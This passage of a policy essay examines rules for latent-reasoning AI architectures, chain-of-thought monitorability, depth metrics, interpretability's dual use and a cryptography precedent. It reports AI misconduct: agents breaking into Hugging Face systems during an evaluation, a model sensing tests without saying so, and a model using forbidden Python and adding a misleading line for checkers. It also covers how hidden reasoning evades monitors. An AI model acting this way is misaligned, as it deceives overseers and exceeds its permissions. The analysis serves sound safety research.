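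The condition "all else equal" makes this rule weak. A company considers a new architecture because it expects the design to be cheaper or more capable, so the condition is almost never met. OpenAI could have followed the recommendation exactly and still built Astra. However, the brief committed the industry body to the view that latent reasoning is significantly worse for safety. A regulator could later cite that view, as could employees who oppose a design within their company.

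### Tests before internal use

When companies claim that their models are safe enough to use, they rely on the argument that current models cannot yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching them, partly because the models need to write down their plans. Latent reasoning would be dangerous mainly because it could make this untrue, so Hubinger proposes testing directly whether models can carry out such sabotage without being caught.

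In such a test, the model receives an ordinary task and a second, harmful task that it must try to complete unnoticed while a monitor watches. The testers try hard to get the model to succeed, because they want to know what it *can* do rather than what it would choose to do. Under Hubinger's rule, companies would use a model internally only if it still failed. He suggests starting with a joint statement by the companies or a call for legislation before anyone attempts a binding ban.

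The monitor may use any tool that the company uses in practice, including interpretability tools. A company could therefore adopt latent reasoning if it learned to read the vectors the model reasons in. If a model failed the test, the company could improve its monitor or remove whatever had made the reasoning harder to follow.

The same rule would apply to an ordinary transformer that had become good at reasoning without text, so it would limit capabilities in general unless monitoring kept pace. The rule therefore covers every cause of unreadable reasoning, though someone who wants to restrict only latent reasoning may see this as a flaw.

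A good test result is also useful only if the monitor is switched on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. A rule based on Hubinger's test would also need to require companies to use the tested monitor on all relevant work.

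### Public reporting

Redwood Research proposed in September 2026 that companies report on all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes unreleased prototypes, because researchers need to learn how new designs affect monitoring while those designs are still easy to drop. Redwood does not ask companies to avoid any design.

Companies would first publish a measure of how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. An outside evaluator would check the figures, but might not need to see the designs. Interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator.

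Companies would also share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed.

Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them is safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research would also like to know roughly what share of research computing power and staff goes into risky designs.

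Reporting doesn't require anyone to agree in advance on which architectures are dangerous, so companies could start before the scientific dispute is settled. It would also produce the evidence needed for a stricter rule. But a company could report a steep decline in readability every six months and carry on.

### How to measure unwritten reasoning

Redwood Research wants companies to publish their systems' opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in March 2026. It is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as written text.

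Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network into a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so they count only the longest chain of dependent operations. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Counting layers would be simpler, but designers disagree about what a layer is, and some layers do more than others.

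Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function to each result, which takes two steps. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output multiplies and adds, which takes three more steps. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

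Programmers can write the same calculation in many ways, some needlessly long. The formal definition therefore takes the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* ( length of the longest path in *C* )

The circuit's size may grow only as a polynomial in the number of weights. Without this limit, an impossibly large table of every input and its answer could replace almost any computation and make it look shallow. Finding the minimum depth is usually impractical, but any circuit that performs the computation gives an upper bound. Google DeepMind's published software calculates an upper bound in seconds from the architecture alone. For its Gemma 3 models, the software's figures are about 28% higher than careful hand calculations.

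The measure also shows how quickly the capacity for unwritten reasoning grows in different designs. The formulas below leave out constant factors. *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the length of each internal vector, *T* is the number of tokens, and *K* is the number of reasoning steps performed in vectors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
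| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors, like Coconut | *L* × *K* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

If a text becomes a thousand times longer, an ordinary transformer gains only about ten steps per layer, while a recurrent network's depth can grow almost a thousandfold.

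### What counts as readable

All these figures depend on which steps count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide, though they admit that both involve judgement. Researchers can check whether someone who sees only a given step can answer questions about the model's reasoning. Or they can look at what training rewarded, since training a model to imitate human writing rewards it for using words as people do.

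Redwood Research makes the second method more exact and calls the result NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". A text step counts as a break in the hidden computation under three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce that output by imitating material people can understand, such as text or computer code.
- The developer has not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
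- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the words as a different kind of data.

Ordinary later training, including rewards for correct answers, does not affect the count, so an inspector can calculate NLS depth before training begins from the design, the training plan and how the company intends to run the model.

Redwood Research also changes the circuit so that each operation can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, with up to 10²⁶ operations in total. More work then fits into each step. This method gives Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, a depth of at most 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate 4,490 for the same model. A legal limit on depth would therefore need to specify the method. For secret designs, Redwood Research recommends reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

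### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is the length of each internal vector, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of a transformer's steps are sums, and adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *n* steps. The 17 is the sum of 2, 7 and 8. The 2 is log₂ 4, because the feed-forward network is typically four times as wide as the hidden size. The 7 is log₂ 128, because attention heads are typically 128 numbers wide, and the 8 covers the smaller operations.

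Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, the depth is

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

Doubling the hidden size would add only 240 steps, and doubling the text length would add 60, but loops and latent steps multiply the total.

| Version of the model | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| One pass per token | 5,160 |
| Two loops through all the layers | 10,320 |
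| Three loops | 15,480 |
| Four loops | 20,640 |
| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 5,160,000 |

According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The example model's depth is slightly above that maximum with four loops and about 300 times the maximum with a thousand latent steps. A limit between 50,000 and a million would separate long latent reasoning from everything in ordinary use, so the exact number should not need much debate.

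Loops are harder to separate from ordinary growth. A depth limit of 17,000 would allow the example model three loops but not four, and it would also forbid an ordinary transformer with 200 similar layers. Forbidding both is reasonable if depth is what makes a model hard to monitor, but regulators would have no obvious place to set the limit.

Redwood Research estimates that depth rises with about the eighth root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year and doubles in roughly three and a half years. Moving from one loop to four would increase depth as much as about seven years of ordinary scaling. Even a few loops are therefore a large change compared with past growth, although each model may look only slightly deeper than some existing one.

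### Where the measure goes wrong

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, appears far deeper than similar models because of a minor calculation. In each of its 61 layers, it runs two long procedures to keep certain numbers in proportion. Each procedure adds about 100 steps, which makes about 12,200 in total (61 × 2 × 100). But each handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't contain meaningful reasoning. Redwood Research accepts that its definition gives the wrong answer here. A company could explain such a case to an evaluator without revealing much, but a strict legal limit would need an exception for it.

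Kimi-K3, another open Chinese model, is harder to judge. Its form of attention keeps a running state and allows longer chains of computation than ordinary attention does. Redwood Research considers this somewhat worrying, though probably less so than the same depth gained by adding layers. A single number that counts the steps in a chain cannot capture that difference, because it does not measure how much work each step does.

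The measure can also make a model look more readable than it is. If training turns a chain of thought into garbled text, the depth stays the same, because the words still count as readable. Redwood Research chose to count them this way so that inspectors could calculate depth in advance. A company could therefore stay well below a depth limit with a model whose reasoning nobody could follow.

Text diffusion models show that depth can mislead in both directions. These models draft many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. If only words pass between rounds, the depth is low, although Redwood Research suspects that people would find the half-finished drafts hard to follow. If vectors also pass between rounds, as in Google's DiffusionGemma, the depth is high. Yet in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) found that model about as easy to monitor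 as Gemma 4, an ordinary model.

A depth limit could therefore have banned a model that passed the monitoring tests. But passing those tests doesn't make the design safe at every size. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* reports that the researchers still understand the model's methods less well than those of comparable ordinary models. Redwood Research expects that tools for reading the vectors will work less well as such models grow.

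Depth is also a poor measure for groups of agents. If models that already reason in vectors began to send those vectors to one another, the amount of hidden computation could grow enormously while the longest chain grew much less. Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation done without readable text.

Even where the count is sensible, nobody has shown how much harder monitoring becomes as depth rises. Redwood Research argues from theory that complicated plans need many steps in sequence, so a shallow model must write some of those steps down. This argument supports using depth as a warning sign but only weakly supports a precise legal limit.

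### Deciding before or after training

A rule about designs applies before training, when a company has only a plan, while a rule about results applies only once testers have a model to examine. Supporters of tests think the later timing is an advantage, because a company is more likely to drop a new architecture in response to clear evidence of harm than to a theoretical argument.

A critic of Hubinger's proposal doubts that clear evidence would arrive in time. A new architecture might make little difference to the first model that used it but let unwritten reasoning improve faster with each generation. A company would then need several generations to notice the trend, and by then it might depend on the design. The critic therefore wants companies to make commitments before they invest heavily in latent reasoning.

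The two sides also disagree about who could judge the evidence fairly. Hubinger admits that deciding how hard testers should push a model to succeed at sabotage is tricky. Too little effort makes a dangerous model look safe, while too much could fail a model over abilities it would never develop in ordinary use. His critic expects each company to argue about this whenever it finishes a model. By then its staff have worked hard on the model and want to release it, so they would tend to decide doubtful cases in its favour.

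Outside testers would help, especially if they chose their methods before seeing the results. Design rules also need judges, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows, but those judges can settle most disputes before the company pays for training, when a rejection costs it much less.

Hubinger replies that a company can always recover from a failed test by reversing the change that caused the problem. His critic points out that this could mean repeating an extremely expensive training run. A company would be tempted to do a little extra training instead and then argue that this had fixed the monitoring.

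How hard it is to go back depends on the architecture. A company can run a looped model with fewer loops, although the model may lose much of its ability, as Huginn did. Wang and colleagues showed that a developer can add feedback late in training, in which case it could return to the version saved just before. A model that learned from the start to reason in vectors has no readable version to return to. The argument for deciding in advance is therefore much stronger for full latent reasoning than for a few loops.

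Tests are also limited to the kinds of misbehaviour that testers thought of. Readable reasoning sometimes reveals problems that nobody was looking for, and an architecture with unreadable reasoning could remove this benefit without changing a model's test scores.

Rules about architecture can miss some losses of monitorability, because reasoning can become harder to monitor without any change of architecture. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written text, but that making the base model better at predicting text does too. They also found that a model can gain more control over what it writes through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text from other models. They call both abilities imperfect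 signs of monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

Hubinger's critic suggests combining a limit on depth with tests, and the evidence favours that. Davies and Bearman report that nobody has confirmed a fully latent design in any leading company's model, so a high limit on depth would disrupt little today, and it would prevent the change that is hardest to reverse. Tests would cover moderate looping and garbled text, where depth is a poor guide. Both rules would still fail if companies could choose their own methods for measuring depth and testing.

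### Better tools instead of a ban

Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, left the July workshop opposed to a ban on recurrence. He considers chain-of-thought monitoring useful at present. But companies adopted written reasoning because it made models more capable, and it was useful for oversight only by luck. If readable text and better performance conflict, he expects companies to choose performance.

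Potts's deeper objection is that a ban could never make a model write down everything. A model does a great deal of internal computation while reading a question, before it produces its first word. It may settle on an answer at that point and then write reasoning that did not lead to it. Some researchers at the workshop were not very worried about misleading text, because current models are not good at deceiving people this way. Potts finds their lack of worry odd, since they expect AI to improve rapidly.

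He concludes that researchers will need to understand internal states whatever architecture companies use, and that they should focus on doing so. He acknowledges that people might expect an interpretability researcher to reach this conclusion. He has little confidence that existing tools will be good enough.

That last admission weakens the case against a ban. Potts gives good reasons to develop better tools, but they don't show that companies should give up readable text before those tools exist. Supporters of a design rule want it partly to give interpretability research more time, and the Frontier Model Forum would drop its preference once the tools were good enough. The two sides disagree about how long a restriction would last and whether companies might come to treat readable text as a permanent solution and neglect the research that Potts wants. A restriction with a review date and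 funding for interpretability would avoid much of that danger.

### What has happened since Astra

Astra's release in September 2026 drew political attention. US senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the model and called for a risk assessment. In November, *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, argued that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

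Companies have made the most progress on reporting. Davies and Bearman checked the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October against five indicators. These covered outside access to the chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture. They also covered measures of how readable the chain of thought is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much better monitors perform when they can read the chain of thought.

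Each of the three companies fully reported only the last of these and gave partial information on the other four. They also used different tests, so outsiders could not compare their models reliably. A shared test would solve this problem, but companies could train their models to do well on it. Davies and Bearman therefore specify what information companies should publish and leave the choice of test open.

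Architecture remains the most sensitive subject. In October, Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that the information could easily leak. This falls short of the regular public figures Redwood Research wants, although an evaluator with this access could calculate a model's depth and publish only the result.

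Publicity alone has not been enough to change a release decision. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported a substantial fall in Astra's monitorability, faced considerable criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

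## Architecture research done for safety, and safety research used for capability

Any rule on architectures would be easier to accept if it left alignment research alone, but the two overlap. Researchers who study how a network works sometimes learn how to build a better one, and some safety researchers design new architectures because they want models that people can inspect. The best-documented case of safety research contributing to a new design began at Anthropic in 2022.

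### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how language models use earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. The motive was safety, since researchers who can work out which computations produce a model's behaviour may be able to predict or correct dangerous behaviour.

They traced much of the ability to a mechanism they called the induction head. Each layer of a transformer runs several copies of the attention step side by side, and each copy is a head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to repeat the token that followed it. After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared twice in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs", but the text says "Mrs Potter". The mechanism needs two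 heads in different layers. One records, at every position, which token came just before. The other searches those records for the current token and copies the token at the matching position.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning jumped over the same period. Removing these heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) strengthens the case somewhat. Without their induction heads, two models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance on made-up sequences, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had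 little effect.

One experiment in the 2022 paper was itself a change of architecture. The researchers let each head blend the key of the current token with the key of the token before it:

*k′*ⱼ = σ(α) *k*ⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training sets α, and σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, but with this change they learned from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. The researchers only wanted to test their explanation, but a regulator could still have seen the change as a way to make models acquire a useful ability sooner.

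### How H3 used the finding

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the same mechanism to improve a rival to the transformer. State space models carry a running state *x* through the text and update it at each token:

*x*ᵢ = *A* *x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B* *u*ᵢ
*y*ᵢ = *C* *x*ᵢ + *D* *u*ᵢ

Here *u* is the input, *y* is the output, and the capital letters are tables of numbers. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, so long texts need far less of it than with ordinary attention. But state space models were worse than transformers at predicting text, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

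Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to recall the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs of letters and numbers, then one of the letters, and has to give the number paired with it. They say the work on induction heads inspired these tests, although they credit the second task to a 2016 paper.

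| Two-layer model | Induction head | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens with one another. They built H3 to do both:

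output = *Q* ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(*K*) ⊙ *V*)

*Q*, *K* and *V* are queries, keys and values, as in attention, and ⊙ is again number-by-number multiplication. SSM₁ holds the last few tokens, so the inner multiplication lets a value through only if the right key came just before it. SSM₂ stores that value for the rest of the text, and the outer multiplication outputs it when the same key appears again.

The researchers compared models with about 125 million weights on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, against 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 20.6 for a transformer, so passing the artificial tests went along with a large improvement over earlier state space models. When the researchers put two attention layers back into each design, H3 improved to 19.6 and beat the transformer,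 but Gated State Spaces improved to 19.8 despite having almost completely failed the induction-head test.

That comparison makes the safety research's contribution look much smaller. Fu and colleagues used the mixed version for their larger models, and in that version the design inspired by induction heads was hardly better than the one it replaced. Without attention layers, a small H3 model averaged 40.4% on a set of language tests, compared with about 50% for transformers of the same size and 53.9% for the mixed version. A mixed model with 1.3 billion weights also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, but that advantage comes from the running state, which state space models had before anyone described induction heads.

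### What became of these designs

The LessWrong post *Interpretability externalities case study* says that Hyena built on H3 and also drew on the induction-heads paper. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving H3 and BASED, another state space model. Tri Dao, who led the H3 project with Daniel Fu, published Mamba with Albert Gu in 2023. Mamba2 was still a standard comparison in 2025, when ASI-Arch searched for new forms of linear attention.

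The attention in Kimi-K3, the open Chinese model, keeps a running state, as H3 does. But linear attention did this before H3 existed, and Fu and colleagues cite it as a loose inspiration for H3, so Kimi-K3 is not evidence that research on induction heads improved today's models.

A commenter on the LessWrong post goes further, saying that no capability advance credited to interpretability has helped a state-of-the-art model or kept working at larger scale. The commenter also warns against taking much comfort from this, because very few new ideas in AI last, whatever inspired them. A handful of failures is therefore weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

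### The argument about publishing

H3 worried some safety researchers enough to start a debate about secrecy. It was one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in 2023. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, as Olsson and colleagues did.

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which interpretability research can speed up AI development. It can lead directly to a better design, give capability researchers an idea to pursue, as it did with H3, or supply tools that make their experiments faster. They found few examples of any of these, but thought this might be because interpretability was still too weak to be useful for anything, including alignment.

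They advised deciding case by case whether to publish. Researchers could first show a finding that might greatly improve capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish routine findings widely. Another example of a known kind of circuit carries little risk, while a fundamental insight into how networks store information might cut the cost of transformers tenfold. They recommended caution when in doubt, because nobody can take back a published idea.

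Several people who replied thought this was far too cautious. Many more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so an open paper on interpretability speeds up the smaller field by a larger proportion. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the induction-heads paper, wanted researchers to think about direct uses of their results but considered indirect effects too hard to predict, and feared that worrying about them would paralyse the field. Others pointed out that interpretability depends partly on software, which gets good when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. One commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models.

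The strongest argument for secrecy came from a commenter who thought alignment and capability research were "all one tech tree". On this view, anyone who understands a network well enough to align it also understands it well enough to improve it, and nobody can tell in advance whether an insight will help alignment or capability more. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into a part for bombs and a part for reactors. If that is right, the lack of harm so far doesn't show what will happen once interpretability works.

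In the discussion of H3, another commenter proposed a compromise in which researchers would study questions that matter mainly for alignment, such as how a model represents values, and avoid general questions about how transformers work. The induction-heads paper was a general study, and capability researchers found a use for it. The objection was that narrow projects address known problems and may miss unanticipated dangers that broad ones could reveal.

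By August 2025, Potts could list several improvements to models that came from interpretability research, but no safety successes. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the network. Potts still favoured serious long-term investment in interpretability because he expected behavioural tests to fail eventually.

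### Transformers with most of their connections removed

Interpretability researchers usually study networks that someone else designed for performance. In an OpenAI project, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers to be easy to understand. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is in use, and each internal unit takes part in many unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues set most weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each table after every training step, and keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

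They trained the models on computer code and gave them 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they deleted as many parts of the network as they could without losing accuracy. The remaining network was on average about 16 times smaller than the one left in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections, few enough to draw on a page. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, another records which kind it was, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the text. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over all the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar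 ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this understanding from circuits to single weights. It reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, which they can't do in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. They say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping sparse models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and explaining each circuit in detail took a researcher about a day.

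They therefore hope to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the internal numbers of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's unit that stores the type of quotation mark and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment worked less well.

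No company would adopt these models to gain an advantage, so they are about as safe to publish as architecture research can be. The next steps are less clearly safe. Gao and colleagues want better training methods and faster software for sparse networks, because the main obstacle is the amount of computation they need. If someone reduced that amount a thousandfold, safety researchers would have a practical design they can read, but the same design might also be more efficient for everyone else.

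### Systems that predict or prove

Other safety researchers want to change what an AI system is for. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that would have no goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Before an ordinary AI agent acts, developers could have Scientist AI estimate how likely the action is to cause harm. The same ability to explain data and predict outcomes would be useful for designing more capable AI, so a system without goals would still have dual uses.

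The Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British government research agency, starts from existing models. Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI* that testing can't rule out danger, since nobody can try every input. He proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed limits. Experts, helped by AI, would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and define what counts as harm. Other AI systems would look for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a set level, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. Developers would also reshape a powerful network, for instance by cutting out parts of it, until such proofs became possible.

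ARIA has launched the programme, and Dalrymple has revised the plan. It now assigns the machine-learning part to a single organisation and allows estimates that become accurate only in the limit, provided that the developers train them against deliberate attempts to find errors. This is easier to achieve than a strict proof but gives a weaker guarantee. Even a strict proof would apply only to the mathematical model, so its guarantee would be no better than the experts' description of the world.

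Safeguarded AI is meant to raise performance as well as safety. Dalrymple wants a demonstration that beats existing operations on both, because he thinks companies won't adopt safe systems that perform worse. He also argues that governments would have a reason to agree to pursue a safe route to advanced AI if people believed it would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. If the MIRI draft blocked the research needed to build superintelligence safely, governments would have to keep the ban indefinitely or abandon it.

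### Tools for reading internal states

The case against latent reasoning depends on people being unable to read a model's vectors. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes the natural language autoencoder, a method Anthropic introduced in 2026 to translate these vectors into English. One network turns a vector from inside the model into a short text, and a second network tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Anthropic trains the two together to make the rebuilt vector close to the original, so the text has to carry much of the vector's information.

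Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and never mentioned in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test, but the translated vectors included a description of it as a constructed scenario. In ten of 16 evaluations, the method found signs more than 5% of the time that the model suspected a test, though in most cases the model hardly ever mentioned this in its written reasoning.

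The tool also exposed a deception by another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions forbade macros and Python scripts, but the model used Python and added a line to its code claiming that it had used no macro. Its written reasoning did not explain this line, but the translation described it as a signal to possible checkers. Such cases are the closest yet to the success story that Potts found lacking in 2025.

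If a model reasons in vectors, as Coconut does, a translator could in principle turn each vector back into text. A company could then use the translator to argue, under Hubinger's proposed test or the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation, that its model's latent reasoning is no harder to oversee than a chain of thought.

The present tool can't support that argument. According to The Decoder, its translations get the general topic right about 64% of the time and specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time, and they regularly contain invented details. If the errors were independent, a reader would get the topic right at ten steps in a row only about 1% of the time. A monitor could notice a bad plan without reading every step correctly, but it would have to sort real warnings from invented ones. The method also takes a lot of compute and reads only one layer at a time. Reading even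 one vector per loop in Huginn, which usually runs 32 loops, would require 32 translations for every token. Training rewards text that is useful to the second network, which doesn't guarantee that a person will understand it correctly.

A regulator would also need an agreed way to check such tools. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) points out that the field has no standard system for auditing its experiments. It cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

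Better tools for reading models also help improve them. Early versions of Opus 4.6, a commercial model, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Translations from the same tool that caught a model deceiving its checkers showed that Opus 4.6 had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to suspect faulty training data, which it later confirmed existed.

### Four papers under Article VIII

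How well a ban could separate safety research from capability research depends on its wording. Suppose researchers proposed four projects after the agreement took effect: H3, OpenAI's sparse transformer, the looped language model Huginn, and U-Net, a network that University of Freiburg researchers published in 2015 to outline cells in microscope images. The table compares the broad version of Article VIII on the If Anyone Builds It website with the narrower November 2025 draft.

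| Project | Website version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | Restricted | Probably free |
| Sparse transformer | Free, but work to make it cheaper might be restricted | Free |
| Huginn | Probably restricted | Probably free, but its training run would need approval |
| U-Net | Probably free | Free |

The Research Controls division would choose which restricted projects to ban and which to monitor, so the H3 and Huginn researchers could not tell from the treaty whether they risked prison or only had to report their work.

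H3 falls under the website version because it makes language models faster to run. The later draft would probably not restrict it, because it improved prediction only slightly, though officials could decide otherwise if they judged the design by what it might become. The limits on training would not have covered H3 either, because its largest model took about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train (by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token), just below the level where developers need approval.

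The sparse transformer makes models worse and more expensive, so neither version restricts it as published. But the website version has no exemption for safety research. It would cover faster software for sparse networks if officials counted those networks among the methods used for frontier models, and it is unclear from the article whether they would.

Of the four designs, only Huginn makes a model's reasoning harder to read, yet the November draft would probably not restrict it, because looping hasn't been shown to save training compute. The article's verification clause is about checking whether countries comply, and officials would have to interpret it broadly to cover the readability of a model's reasoning. Inspectors would still see Huginn, since its training run was large enough to need their approval.

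U-Net was designed for a medical use, which the November draft explicitly encourages, but developers later put networks of this type at the core of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Readers of the 2015 paper would not have predicted that. Fu and colleagues designed H3 for language modeling and also used it to detect epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity that were too long for a transformer to process, setting a new record on that task. A hospital could have sponsored that work under the exemption for applications, and language-model researchers would still have got the architecture.

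### Possible exemptions for safety work

The simplest exemption would cover research whose stated purpose is safety. It would have protected the induction-heads paper and the sparse transformer. It would also protect anyone who added a paragraph about safety to a grant application, and to prevent this, officials would have to judge applicants' sincerity. Even sincere researchers can't control what others do with a result, as H3 shows. A stated purpose might reasonably decide a doubtful case, but it can't be the main test.

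Officials could instead exempt any architecture that doesn't beat a standard transformer by more than a fixed amount at the same training compute. The sparse transformer would easily qualify, and nobody would have to guess at researchers' motives. But the result depends on which models officials compare. H3 on its own was worse than a transformer but much better than earlier state space models, and with two attention layers added, it was better than a transformer. Small tests can also miss much of a gain that grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

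Nobody can measure a gain until the research is done, so this exemption can't determine which projects may start. It would work better as a condition for publishing a design or training a larger model. It would miss the induction-heads paper, which was influential because other people turned its explanation into a test.

The third possibility is to license certain laboratories to do restricted work in private. Safeguarded AI already has a similar arrangement. Its theoretical work is open, but the single organisation responsible for machine learning must follow strict security rules, and much of its research won't be public by default. A licence could let such a group study even a powerful new design if it seemed important for safety.

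Secrecy would do the most harm in fields that depend on outside researchers. OpenAI released the weights and code of its sparse transformers, and the 2026 study of individual weights used one of those models. If such research required a licence, each new group would need permission before it could check or extend the work. University students, who do much of the research on interpretability, might choose another subject.

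Regulators would also have to decide who gets a licence. The leading AI companies have the chips and the interpretability teams, but they would gain the most from a better architecture. In the 2023 debate, people disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team was free to follow its own interests or under pressure to help the rest of the company. A licence would keep a discovery from competitors, but the licensed company's own engineers could still use it. Universities and public institutes that don't sell models would be safer licence holders, though governments would have to pay for their chips.

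## Cryptography: the earlier attempt to restrict the publication of algorithms

The United States has tried to license the publication of algorithms before. From the 1950s until 1996, it listed civilian encryption as a munition alongside tanks and missiles, so exporters needed permission from the State Department. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their plans from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications.

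These rules also applied to university researchers, whose exports were equations and a few pages of code. That makes cryptography the closest precedent for Article VIII of the MIRI draft.

### Warnings and secrecy orders

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Researchers at MIT followed with RSA, a practical system for encrypting and signing messages, which they formally published in 1978. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secret material but, according to an internal history, still regarded their technique as classified.

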